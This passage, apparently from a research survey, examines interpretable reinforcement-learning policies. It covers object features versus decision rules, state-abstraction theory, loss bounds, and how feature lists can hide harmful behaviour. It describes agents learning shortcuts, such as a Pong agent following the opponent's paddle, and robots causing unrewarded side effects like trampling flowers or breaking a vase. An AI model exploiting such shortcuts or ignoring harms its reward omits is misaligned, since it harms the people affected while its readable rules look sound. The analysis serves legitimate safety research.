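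Agents found the same shortcuts in the rewritten Kangaroo and Bank Heist as in the originals, which suggests that the shortcuts come from the games' design rather than a quirk of the old software. On 15 games, PPO agents again mostly did worse on the variations than on the unmodified games. Testing a suspicion is also much faster now, because training for 100 million steps on a single graphics processor takes under an hour from pixels and under 17 minutes from object lists.

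### COMET and the difference between cause and correlation

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that listing objects does not by itself separate the ball's height from the opponent's. Their tool, COMET, is designed to recover the rules the game uses to update its objects. In Pong, such rules would show that the opponent moves because of the ball, and that the ball would keep flying if the opponent stood still.

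COMET works in four steps:

1. It records some play, including the contents of the game's memory at every step, and extracts the objects from each frame.
2. It uses symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to link each property of an object to a memory cell. For example, the ball's height might equal the value of one cell minus 14.
3. It searches in the same way for the rule that updates each of these cells. If the height cell grows by the value of a second cell at every step, COMET adds the second cell to its list and looks for that cell's rule too. It continues until the list is empty.
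4. It gives the formulas to a language model, which names the cells. In this example, the model correctly called the second cell the ball's vertical velocity.

Dillies and colleagues applied COMET, a tool for finding causes, to the games Pong and Freeway, using one episode of human play for each. In Pong, it found the cells for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed, but it also used the ball's vertical speed as the opponent's speed. The two usually match because the opponent follows the ball, and the same correlation misled the agents. The true rule compares the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle and then moves the paddle. That takes a longer formula, and the search is biased towards short ones.

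They suggest addressing this through intervention, by changing the ball's speed in memory and seeing whether the rule for the opponent changes with it. They had altered memory cells by hand to check COMET's output, but had not yet built this step into the tool. They also did not train an agent on the extracted rules. Their claim that such models reduce the danger of shortcuts is plausible, but these two examples do not test it.

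### Would a different feature list have revealed the fault?

The Pong case is good evidence that named features can help people find faults. The tree let people replace a vague worry about neural networks with a specific claim, that the agent compares the paddles, and test it in a decisive experiment. A single deletion then fixed the fault. HackAtari can detect that something is wrong with an agent that has no readable features, but it can't identify the fault as precisely or provide such a simple fix.

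But the opponent's paddle could appear in the tree only because it was on the list of hand-designed features. Two thought experiments show how much depended on this, though nobody has run either in full.

First, if the feature list had never included the opponent, the agent could not have learned the shortcut, and its tree would have accurately described sensible play. But nobody would have discovered what the pixel-based agents were doing. VIPER's Pong tree, which played perfectly without the opponent's position, comes close to this case.

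The problem is worse if the tree is supposed to explain a network that copies the height of the opponent's paddle. Such a network could be distilled into a tree that can only use the ball and the agent's own paddle. During ordinary play, the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at about the same height, so the tree can imitate the network closely by following the ball. The tree would play well, but a reader who saw its rule "move up if the ball is higher" would wrongly believe that the network follows the ball too.

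For the second thought experiment, suppose that the list contains the agent's own paddle and one other feature, called "target height", which the extractor secretly computes from the opponent's paddle. The tree might be:

```
if target_height > paddle_height + 2: move up
else if target_height < paddle_height - 2: move down
else: stay
```

This rule is very clear and looks like exactly what a designer would want. In ordinary play, the ball might be at 120, the opponent at 118 and the agent's paddle at 95. The target height is then 118, and the agent correctly moves up. But if the opponent is frozen at 60 while the ball approaches at 120, the target height is 60, so the agent moves down and misses. This agent has the same fault as the 2024 agent, although no line of its tree mentions the opponent.

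Such a feature could arise by accident. A network trained to report the ball's height from ordinary Pong frames could learn to infer it from the opponent's paddle, which is larger than the ball and does not flicker. A cautious reader who compared the feature's value with the ball's actual height in a sample of those frames would usually find them within a few pixels of each other, and would probably accept the feature's name. Freezing the opponent would expose the error within a few points of the game, but the reader would find no reason in the tree to try this.

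## Does the readability lie in the features or in the decision rule?

The imaginary "target height" agent has a rule that anyone can follow, but one of its features misleads the reader. Conversely, a neural network can take in the correctly named heights of the ball and the paddle and combine them in a way that nobody can follow. Either the features or the decision rule can make a policy unreadable, and researchers have argued for each as the more important.

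### Simulatability and decomposability

The argument that readability lies in the features starts from two terms, "simulatable" and "decomposable", which Glanois and colleagues borrowed from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton defines a model as simulatable if a person can work through it in reasonable time, and as decomposable if every part of it makes intuitive sense. A node in a medical decision tree makes intuitive sense if it matches a plain description such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

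Simulatability depends mostly on ρ, but unclear inputs alone rule out decomposability. In the Atari trees of *ReShap*, for example, a reader can follow every test on F₁ to F₁₆ and still not know what in the game makes the agent turn left.

Lipton also observed that "simulatable" can refer to reading the whole model or to computing one output. VIPER's Pong tree has 769 nodes to read, but if it were balanced, one decision would take only about nine tests. Lipton concluded that no family of models is interpretable by nature, since a deep tree or a very long list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact network.

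He also had reservations about decomposability. In a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the feature list also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. If the list omits age, and old people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, vaccination can look harmful. The name "vaccinated" is clear in both models, but its weight means something different in each.

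Later papers have kept Lipton's terms, but some require less of the features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model decomposable if people can analyse its components independently. Sixteen anonymous features could meet that standard. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that tested simulatability by asking people for a formula's output, and decomposability by asking them how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. A person can answer either question without knowing what the variables stand for, so a good result reveals little about the features.

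### The child-welfare model

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) make the most direct case that readability lies in the features, arguing in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They base this on work in five fields, including online education, heart surgery and satellite monitoring.

Their most detailed example is a model that gave social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The model was a lasso regression, a weighted sum in which training sets many of the weights to zero. It had more than 400 features, all made by hand and written in ordinary language. The team showed the social workers how much each feature had contributed to a score, and found that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation.

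Some features were awkwardly worded, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed to have nothing to do with the risk. One expert understood the feature showing that two parental birth dates were missing, but could not see why the model lowered a child's risk score because of it.

Zytek and colleagues therefore split "interpretable feature" into several properties:

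- A readable feature uses words or codes that its users know.
- An understandable feature refers to a real-world quantity that they can reason about.
- A meaningful feature is one that they have reason to connect with the outcome.
- A simulatable feature is one that they could recompute from the raw data.

In one example of predicting a car's top speed, "horsepower" is readable, understandable and meaningful. "Color is blue" is readable but not meaningful, and "x12" is not readable, although it may predict the speed well. The same distinctions apply to agents. VIPER's list of Pong features includes the paddle's jerk, which is a real physical quantity with a correct name, but it is hard to see why a player would need it.

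The team also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features or an equivalent phrase, from 19 leading conferences and journals since 2015. Of these, 49 claimed to generate interpretable features, but only 18 offered a concrete definition of one. Across all 106 papers, 30 gave at least a brief definition of interpretability or a way to measure it. Seven of those 30 counted a feature as interpretable if people had selected or engineered it or a similar feature. The child-welfare features met that standard but still confused their users. Only one paper measured feature interpretability directly with a user study, in which 35 people used each feature's formula to calculate its value on new data.

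The child-welfare case is good evidence that poor features can make a simple model hard to read, but not that good features are enough to make a model readable, because the model was a weighted sum throughout. The team's experience in other fields suggests that the right features depend on who is reading. Security analysts found the raw network logs more useful than the features computed from them, because the logs were familiar and the analysts could see from them what to investigate. A developer debugging the same model might well prefer the features.

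### Older objections to hand-made descriptions

Long before interpretable agents, McDermott (1976) raised a similar worry in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticising programmers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Someone who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what they need to prove, and may mislead many people, most of all themselves. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later used McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" to name this fallacy (*wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

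McDermott's test is easy to apply to the three-line Pong tree. With the names removed, its first line becomes "if G0034 > G0035 + 2: move up". The agent plays exactly as before, but a reader now has to examine the extractor to learn that these numbers are heights, and whose heights they are. Examining it is useful because the reader would also discover whether the old names were accurate.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related complaint in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). A typical AI problem of the time involved a hungry person, a chair and a banana hanging out of reach. Researchers gave the program relevant facts, such as that a person can stand on a chair, so it never had to look at a room and work out which things in it mattered. Brooks thought that this abstraction was the hard part of intelligence, and that researchers were doing it themselves and leaving the program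 only a search. He instead built robots that link sensors to actions without a central description of the world. Agents that learn from pixels come closer to meeting his objection than agents with readable features.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) went further, arguing that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought even in principle. They rejected the idea of a "representation module" that supplies finished descriptions to a reasoning program. One program they criticized was BACON, which had rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. BACON received each planet's distance from the sun, D, and orbital period, P, then searched for a combination that is the same for every planet and found D³/P². With D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years, this ratio is 1³/1² = 1 for the Earth and 5.2³/11.86² ≈ 1 for Jupiter.

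The arithmetic is easy once the table has just those two columns. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them, and choosing the right two quantities was a large part of his achievement. In the terms used for agents, BACON's designers supplied the features φ, and BACON then discovered the rule ρ.

Chalmers and colleagues also criticised the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies between two written descriptions. Its creators, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, replied six years later in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998). They agreed that the choice of description matters a great deal, but argued that researchers can still learn from studying the matching process separately. They added that their descriptions usually contained irrelevant and misleading facts, so the program had to select among many possible matches. In some experiments,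 the descriptions came from other programs that had produced them for other purposes.

Their reply suggests asking whether an agent's feature list includes things the agent should ignore, and whether the list was made for a purpose other than this agent. OCAtari's object list for Pong does well on both questions because it includes the opponent's paddle and serves many agents. The pruned SCoBots list does worse because it leaves out the opponent.

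SCoBots have a separate φ, and their scores are some evidence against the claim that perception is inseparable from the rest of cognition. But people adjusted φ for each game, which is the kind of help Chalmers and colleagues had in mind.

These critics were all asking how much intelligence to credit to a program. But someone who wants to understand an agent can welcome a designer's help with the features φ if it makes the agent clearer. That help becomes a problem when the reader mistakes a short decision rule ρ for the whole explanation.

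### A relabelling test

McDermott's renaming removes only the labels, which a reader can restore from the documentation. A slightly stronger change shows more clearly how much the features contribute to readability.

Let b be the ball's height and p the paddle's height in Pong, this time measured downwards from the top of the screen. A simple rule is "move down if b − p is above 0". Now describe the same state with two other numbers:

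u = b + p
v = 2b + p

This loses no information, because b = v − u and p = 2u − v. Substituting these into the old rule gives

b − p = (v − u) − (2u − v) = 2v − 3u,

so the rule becomes "move down if 2v − 3u is above 0". If the ball is at 120 and the paddle at 95, then b − p = 25. In the new description, u = 215 and v = 335, so 2v − 3u = 670 − 645 = 25 as well. The two rules agree in every possible state.

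The two rules are also equally long. Written out in full as code, `1*b - 1*p > 0` and `2*v - 3*u > 0` have the same number of characters and take the same number of steps to compute. But the first rule plainly makes the paddle follow the ball, while the second looks like arbitrary algebra. (u is twice the height of the point midway between ball and paddle, but v has no natural description.) Since the rules have the same behaviour and length, the difference in readability must come from the features.

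A reader who knows the definitions of u and v can recover the original rule in a minute here, because there are only two short equations to solve. But no such short formulas link the features in *ReShap*'s Atari trees to objects in the game.

The test can also be reversed by keeping b and p but replacing the one-line rule with a neural network that chooses the same actions. A network with two layers of 64 units, the size Delfosse and colleagues used for SCoBots, and three outputs for up, down and stay has 4,547 adjustable numbers. The features and behaviour are unchanged, but the reason for any move is now spread over thousands of multiplications, so the loss of readability must come from the decision rule.

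### What a readable decision rule adds

Delfosse and colleagues judged their own agents the same way. A SCoBot uses named objects and distances even before distillation, but they write that its network lacks the interpretability they need. They also cite a 2022 result by Çağlar Aytekin that any network made of ReLU units, the most common kind, is equivalent to a decision tree. Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off the network reduces to a weighted sum, so a tree can test the units one after another. Such a tree would usually be too large to read, with a long weighted sum at each node, so expressing a rule as a tree is not enough to make it readable.

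User studies support the preference for ordinary trees. Kohler and colleagues cite the teams of Alex Freitas, David Martens and Wouter Verbeke, who reported in 2010 and 2011 that trees were easier to understand than models built on equations, such as linear formulas, oblique trees and neural networks. The studies concerned classification, for example predicting what a protein does. The ranking could differ for someone monitoring an agent, who may have to follow hundreds of decisions in a row.

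Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements a computer can make. They use computing time as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the policy's size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These two kinds of effort match Lipton's two kinds of simulatability.

The team distilled roughly 40,000 policies, some 35,000 for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies came in 15 varieties, from linear formulas and trees of different sizes to networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units. The team had to rewrite them all as plain Python because, when measured in their original software, policies of the same type got nearly the same score regardless of size.

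Whether trees or networks were more interpretable depended on the measure. Trees were more interpretable when measured by computing time, as in the user studies. But a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size, as Lipton had argued. A network had the best balance between score and interpretability on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. Kohler and colleagues take the agreement with earlier findings as support for their method, but this support is fairly weak because nobody asked people to read these particular policies.

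They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict both measures from properties of the task. The importance of all the properties adds up to 100. The number of state dimensions, which in these tasks is the number of features, came first by a wide margin:

| Property of the task | Importance for computing time | Importance for size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of state dimensions | 80.87 | 35.52 |
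| Length of the expert's episodes | 11.39 | 9.28 |
| Gap between the expert's score and the score that counts as a solution | 1.15 | 17.37 |
| Expert's score | 1.51 | 16.80 |
| Score that counts as a solution | 1.41 | 14.26 |
| Score of random play | 2.26 | 4.75 |
| Number of action dimensions | 1.41 | 2.02 |

("Expert" here means the trained network that each policy imitates.)

Some of this is arithmetic, because a linear policy has one coefficient per feature, plus a constant, for each action. That makes 9 numbers for Mountain Car, which has two features and three actions, and 3,258 for Seaquest, which has 180 features and 18 actions. The experiment also covered only 16 tasks, so the ranking of the smaller factors may not hold elsewhere. But the main finding is plausible, and none of the policies solved Seaquest.

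The result is also odd because the measures were supposed to describe the decision rule, yet the best predictor of both was a property of φ. A designer who wants a short rule should first shorten the feature list. But, as with the Mountain Car formula, the measures don't account for what the features mean, so the Pong rule would score the same in b and p as in u and v.

### Better features make shorter trees

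The features and the decision rule also affect each other during training, as an experiment with SCoBots shows. Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation extractor, so the agents received only the objects and their properties. The neural networks did noticeably worse on one of the nine games, Seaquest, but the decision trees did worse on six.

Delfosse and colleagues explain that a network, unlike a tree, can recompute a relation internally. A single network unit can calculate the vertical distance b − p, but a standard tree tests only one variable at a time.

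A decision tree can need many more tests when the difference between two positions is not one of its features. As a rough calculation, suppose heights in Pong run from 34 to 190, and the tree is allowed to choose wrongly only when ball and paddle are within 8 pixels of each other. If b − p, the ball's height minus the paddle's, is a feature, one test is enough. Without it, the tree can divide the ball's range into ten bands of up to 16 pixels and, within each band, compare the paddle with the middle of the band. Separating the bands takes nine tests and each band needs one more, so the tree contains 19 tests instead of one. This may be part of the reason why VIPER's Pong tree, whose features include positions but no distances, needed 769 nodes.

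The longer tree is also harder to understand. A reader sees comparisons like "ball above 130" and "paddle below 122" and has to work out that together they mean "follow the ball". Delfosse and colleagues also make this point, and add that experts can't use a relation to guide the agent unless it is represented explicitly.

The Seaquest result is puzzling because the pruned feature list for that game contains no relations, so there would have been nothing to remove from it. The test presumably started from a longer list.

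Adding the right features can make a tree shorter, better and clearer, but a short tree is not a reliable sign of good features. In an extreme case, a designer could add a feature called best_move, which a large neural network computes from the pixels. The whole decision rule would then be "do best_move", which is short, fast and easy to read. All the reasoning would have moved into φ, and neither the tree nor its size would show this. Distances avoid this problem because anyone can recompute them from the positions of two objects. In the terms of Zytek and colleagues, such features are simulatable.

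### What each half contributes

The features determine what an explanation can be about. The decision rule determines whether a person can trace how those things lead to an action. Examples of all four combinations exist:

| | Decision rule short enough to follow | Decision rule too complex to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Features with a plain meaning** | *ReShap*'s LunarLander trees: a reader can predict an action and say what in the situation led to it | SCoBots before distillation: a reader knows what information the agent has, but not how it combines it |
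| **Features without a plain meaning** | *ReShap*'s Atari trees: a reader can predict an action from the feature values, but cannot connect it to the game | Networks that learn from pixels: a reader can do neither |

When an agent has named features but an opaque network, people can still delete a feature they distrust and retrain the agent. A small tree built on anonymous features lets them calculate exactly when the action will change, though only in terms of numbers like F₇. Repairing the Pong agent required both a readable tree and a named object to delete.

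This supports a weaker version of the claim by Zytek and colleagues. Features limit how well a person can understand a policy, and a complicated decision rule can keep their understanding far below that limit. How much the features and the rule each matter to actual readers is uncertain, because the evidence comes from separate studies of different people and models. Researchers could test this directly by giving people agents of all four kinds that play the same game equally well, then asking them to predict the agents' actions in situations that never came up in training.

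## What does an agent lose when its features leave something out?

A missing feature limits the agent as well as the person interpreting it, because the agent has to act the same way in all states with the same feature values. But most omissions do no harm. A Pong agent, for example, doesn't need to know the ball's colour. Researchers use the theory of state abstraction to work out which states an agent can safely treat as one, and how much reward it can lose by merging the wrong ones.

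*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that approaches to abstraction differ mainly in what information they treat as important. In the definitions below, information is important if it affects the reward.

### When is it safe to merge two states?

Li, Walsh and Littman brought the definitions then in use into one scheme in 2006, which Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise. Three of its conditions for merging two states matter most here. From strictest to loosest, they are:

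- **Same rewards and dynamics.** Every action earns the same immediate reward in both states and has the same chance of leading to each group of merged states.
- **Same optimal action values.** Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then playing as well as possible. It has to be equal in both states for every action, including the bad ones.
- **Same optimal action.** The same action is best in both states, although it may be worth far more in one of them.

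(The scheme also has a condition between the first two, that action values agree under every policy, and one between the last two, that the best action and its value agree.)

A designer can drop more features when the remaining ones have to preserve less. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a small grid whose state consists of the agent's coordinates X and Y, a Colour and a Counter. The agent can move or press one of two buttons. The first raises the Counter and always carries a penalty of 1 point. The second raises the Colour and carries a penalty of 1 point plus the current Colour. Preserving the optimal action values requires X, Y and Colour, because Colour affects the value of pressing the second button, even though an optimal agent never presses it. Preserving only the best action and its value requires X and Y, and preserving the best action alone requires just X.

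An agent that planned with X alone ended up with a worse policy. Walsh and colleagues report that every condition except "same optimal action" guarantees that the best plan for the merged states is also best for the original ones.

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to a room with a chest of 10 coins. The right door earns the agent 2 coins immediately and leads to a room with a chest of 1 coin. The best action in both rooms is to open the chest, so the loosest condition merges them into one state. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going right is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. But the merged state has a single value, say the average of 5.5. Going left then appears to be worth 4.95 and going right 6.95, so the agent picks the wrong door.

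The features were good enough for the right policy, "go left, then open the chest", but the planning method failed to find it. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search over whole policies may still succeed, and distillation should too, because a network that receives the full state can choose the left door and a tree only has to copy that choice. How much a feature list can leave out therefore depends partly on the method used to learn the decision rule.

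### Abstraction error and the loss bound

Two states in a real task rarely have exactly equal values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, a longer version of their 2016 conference paper, studied what happens when the values are only close. Raman and colleagues apply the result to named features. They define the abstraction error of a feature set as the largest disagreement it hides:

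ε = max |Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)|,

where the maximum covers every action a and every pair of states with φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). If V* is the best possible value with the full state and V_φ is the value of the best policy for the merged states, then in every state

V*(s) − V_φ(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps:

1. Merging replaces the action values of several states with an average, which can be wrong by up to ε. The errors also affect the estimates of later steps, so in total an action value can be wrong by ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).
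2. The agent may overrate a bad action by that much and underrate a good one by the same amount. A single choice can therefore cost it 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. It may make such a choice at every step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies the total by 1/(1 − γ) again.

Raman and colleagues illustrate the role of features with four states, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a ring. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns 1 point for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The designer can give the agent only one yes-or-no feature, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3".

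With the first feature, the agent can follow the rule "if even, move right, otherwise stay", which is optimal. With the second, it can recognise state 3 and stay there, but it has to choose one action for states 1, 2 and 4. Staying would strand it in 2 and 4, so it does best to keep moving in one direction until it reaches 3. The cost is that it walks away from state 1, where it should have stayed. With γ = 0.9 and the agent moving right, the values are:

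| Starting state | Full state | "Even" | "Divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.07 |

Raman and colleagues give the two averages as 9.5 and 9.1. "Even" has an abstraction error of 0 because states 1 and 3 have the same action values, and so do states 2 and 4. "Divisible by 3" has an error of 1.9 because staying is worth 10 in state 1 but 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in state 2.

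### How much does the bound promise?

For the weaker feature, the bound allows a loss of up to 2 × 1.9/0.1² = 380. The largest loss in the table is 0.9, and no policy in this world can have a value above 10.

The problem extends beyond this example. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With an abstraction error of 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 20, twice the largest possible loss. The bound is informative only when 2ε/(1 − γ)² is less than 1/(1 − γ), so ε has to be below (1 − γ)/2, or 0.05 here. Abel and colleagues themselves call the bound meaningless above this threshold. With γ = 0.99, a common choice for games, values can reach 100 and ε has to be below 0.005.

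Using the bound also requires Q*, which nobody knows for a game like Pong, so in practice the values have to come from a trained network and include its errors. Abel and colleagues proved another bound for states with similar rewards and dynamics, and that similarity can be checked without solving the task. But this bound is much looser, and it grows with the number of states. For four states, γ = 0.9 and differences of up to 0.1, it allows a loss of up to 740.

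Raman and colleagues write that a tighter bound is difficult to obtain because the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is standard in this field. The factor is standard in existing proofs, but that doesn't rule out a better proof. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a bound with a single factor of 1/(1 − γ), though it limits the error in the estimated values, not the loss from acting on them. A counterexample in the paper shows that even this bound needs an extra condition on how the states are grouped.

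The bound is more useful when ε = 0, because the loss is then 0 for any γ. When ε is above zero, it may still help to compare feature sets, and Raman and colleagues use it this way to select features automatically. It ranks the two features in the ring correctly, but the bound does not guarantee a correct ranking, so Raman and colleagues assume one for a later theorem. One reason the ranking could be wrong is that ε depends on the single worst pair of states, which the agent may almost never visit.

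### Merged states and missing history

Omitting a feature can also change the kind of problem the agent faces. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Markov property, which means the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and reward, without any earlier history. A feature list may lack this property, even though the full game state normally has it.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example with five states and two actions, a and b. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Taking action a in 2a then leads to state 3 and earns nothing, while taking it in 2b leads to state 4 and earns 1 point. When 2a and 2b are merged into a single state, 2, taking action a there earns 0 points if the agent arrived by action a and 1 point if it arrived by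 action b. The reward depends on history that the features no longer contain, so the problem has become partially observable.

The apparent rules of the game now also depend on how the agent behaves. If it chooses b in state 1 nine times out of ten, action a in state 2 seems to be worth 0.9 points on average. If it starts choosing b more or less often, that average changes even though the game does not. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that this dependence can lead a learning algorithm to make an arbitrarily large number of mistakes, even if it makes a limited number with the full state.

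Memory can sometimes recover the missing information, as the extra frames do in Pong, and a feature such as the ball's velocity can replace that memory. But a fixed amount of memory may not be enough, however large it is. In an example by Allen and colleagues, an agent can repeat one action any number of times, and must then remember what happened before the first repetition to know which of two merged states it is in. An ordinary decision tree has no memory of earlier steps except what its designers included as features.

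The omission also matters to the person reading the tree. In the five-state example, someone who reads the rule "in state 2, take action a" can predict exactly what the agent will do but not what will happen next.

### Decision trees have the same problem with complete features

In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) found that training a tree directly on the reward makes a problem partially observable even if the features omit nothing. Their test world is a square of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. The agent's coordinates, x and y, identify its cell. The best tree needs only one test, moving the agent right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise.

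Kohler and colleagues used a 2021 method by Nicholay Topin and colleagues, in which an agent builds a tree by asking questions. At each turn, the agent either moves or asks a question such as "is x ≤ 1?". Each answer narrows down where the agent could be, and each move erases that information, so the agent could again be anywhere on the grid. To produce a tree, the agent has to base each choice only on the answers since its last move, because it would have no reason to ask questions if it could use the coordinates directly.

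Before its first question, the agent cannot distinguish the four cells, just as if φ had merged them. Yet it should move down at once in the top right cell and move right in the bottom left cell. The value of asking a question first depends on how often the agent is in each cell, which depends on the policy it is still learning.

With the coordinates available, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found the best policy in 50% of training runs across many settings. When it had to rely on questions, it found the best tree in only 3%. It often ended up with a tree with no tests, which always makes the same move. Variants that could use the coordinates during training, but not afterwards, did better but were still unreliable.

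To check whether partial observability caused the failures, Kohler and colleagues built a task in which the next state is random whatever the agent does, so earlier actions reveal nothing about it, as in classification. The same kind of training then consistently found the best tree. The contrast is good evidence that partial observability was the cause, though it comes from very small worlds and one way of growing trees. Some other methods, which fix the tree's shape in advance and adjust its tests gradually, can perform well.

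Kohler and colleagues recommend such methods or distillation. Distillation avoids the difficulty because the network receives all the features at once while it learns. But distillation cannot make up for a feature that φ leaves out. If the network acts differently in two states that the tree's features merge, the tree can copy the network's action in only one of them.

### Features about which the reward is silent

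The losses described so far are all losses of reward. Abstraction error is a difference between Q-values, which are sums of reward, so an omission contributes to this error only if it affects the reward.

We can write the state as s = (x, e), where e is one feature and x is everything else. Even if e affects neither the reward nor how x changes, the agent's actions may still change e.

- With one step left, the value of action a is just the immediate reward R(x, a), which does not depend on e.
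- With two steps left, it is R(x, a) plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next x. Neither part depends on e.
- The same reasoning works for any number of steps, so Q*(x, e, a) is the same for every value of e.

Two states that differ only in e therefore have identical action values. Dropping e adds nothing to the abstraction error, and if the features keep all of x, then ε = 0 and the loss is guaranteed to be zero. A designer can drop e even under the strictest condition, which requires the same rewards and dynamics. The Counter in Walsh and colleagues' grid is a feature of this kind. It would be just as safe to drop if it counted injuries, as long as no reward depended on it.

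Suppose a delivery robot can cross a flower bed or go around it. It earns 1 point on arrival, delayed by two steps if it crosses and three if it goes around. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, crossing is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and going around is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. These values are the same whether the bed is intact or already trampled, so the feature "bed is intact" doesn't help predict them, and the optimal robot crosses either way.

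Now suppose the owners would give up 5 points to keep the bed intact. With that penalty in the reward, crossing an intact bed is worth 0.81 − 5 = −4.19, while crossing a trampled one is still worth 0.81. Although only the reward has changed, the abstraction error from omitting the feature rises from 0 to 5, and the best action now depends on that feature.

The robot tramples the flowers because its reward leaves them out, and it would do the same if it had the missing feature. But without that feature, its decision rule can't include the flower bed, so a reader sees only a sensible rule for taking the shorter route. The score and the abstraction error can't reveal the omission either, because both depend on the same incomplete reward.

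Networks that learn their own features can drop such information too. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) trained small networks on images with a patch in one corner that could take two values. In some versions the agent's actions controlled the patch, and in some the patch determined the reward. Pendharkar then tested whether a simple classifier could recover the patch's value from the network's internal description. For networks trained with reward labels, the classifier recovered the value perfectly when the patch affected the reward. Otherwise it did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time, even when the agent controlled the patch. The images were artificial and tiny, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

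Ignoring whatever doesn't affect the reward is often an advantage. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses this property to make agents ignore irrelevant changes in the background, such as flickering. But the same method would also make an agent ignore a trampled flower bed if the reward didn't depend on it.

Another approach is to keep whatever the agent can influence. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, warn that features learned from a reward may omit things essential for other tasks. They study agents that maximise their influence over the future instead of a reward, and prove that under certain conditions the resulting features preserve everything the agent can control. Those features would include the flower bed, but could omit things the agent needs to know and can't affect, such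 as the colour of a traffic light. Similarly, in Pendharkar's tests, four methods that learned without reward labels all failed to keep a patch that determined the reward but changed unpredictably and outside the agent's control.

Correcting the reward later may not be enough if the feature list stays the same. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2019 experiment with a combination lock that has three dials of five digits each. The right-hand dial did not matter in the training task, and dropping it reduced the number of states from 125 to 25. The agent then learned a second lock much faster. But on another lock, where the reward did depend on that dial, the agent with the shorter description did worse than one that had learned from all 125 states.

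A penalty for side effects can have the same problem. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) notes that an agent's model may contain only the features related to its task, so that side effects depend on history the model does not record. If the robot's owners penalized it 5 points for trampling an intact bed, it would sometimes lose points for crossing and sometimes not, and its features would not distinguish the two cases. It might learn to avoid the bed altogether, but it could not learn to cross only when the flowers were already gone.

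## Can a policy that has been read and formally checked still do harm?

A policy that has been read and formally checked can still do harm if the harm depends on something its features leave out. The policy's decision rule cannot respond to a difference that the features don't capture, and that difference cannot appear in the rule's text. A proof that describes the world only in terms of those features cannot account for the difference either.

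### A robot, a goal and a vase

Suppose a robot has to cross a 5 by 5 grid from the bottom left corner, (1, 1), to the top right corner, (5, 5), one cell at a time. Its features are its own position and the position of the goal. Before each run, someone puts a vase on one of the other 23 cells at random, and it breaks if the robot enters that cell. The robot follows this tree:

```
if x < goal_x: move right
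else: move up
```

The tree is about as readable as a policy can be, and it is easy to prove that the robot reaches the goal in 8 steps, the fewest possible. The goal is four columns and four rows away, and each move brings the robot one column or one row closer.

The vase is equally likely to be on any of 23 cells, and the robot passes through 7 of them on the way, so it breaks the vase in 7/23 of its runs, or about 30%. No other rule that reaches the goal using only these features can do better, even by choosing a route at random, because every route between the corners crosses at least 7 of those cells and the features contain no information about where the vase is.

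A robot that could detect the vase would never have to break it or take an extra step. The route along the bottom and up the right side shares no cells with the route up the left side and along the top, apart from the two corners, so the vase can block only one of them. A single additional yes-or-no feature is enough:

```
if vase_on_lower_route and y < goal_y: move up
else if x < goal_x: move right
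else: move up
```

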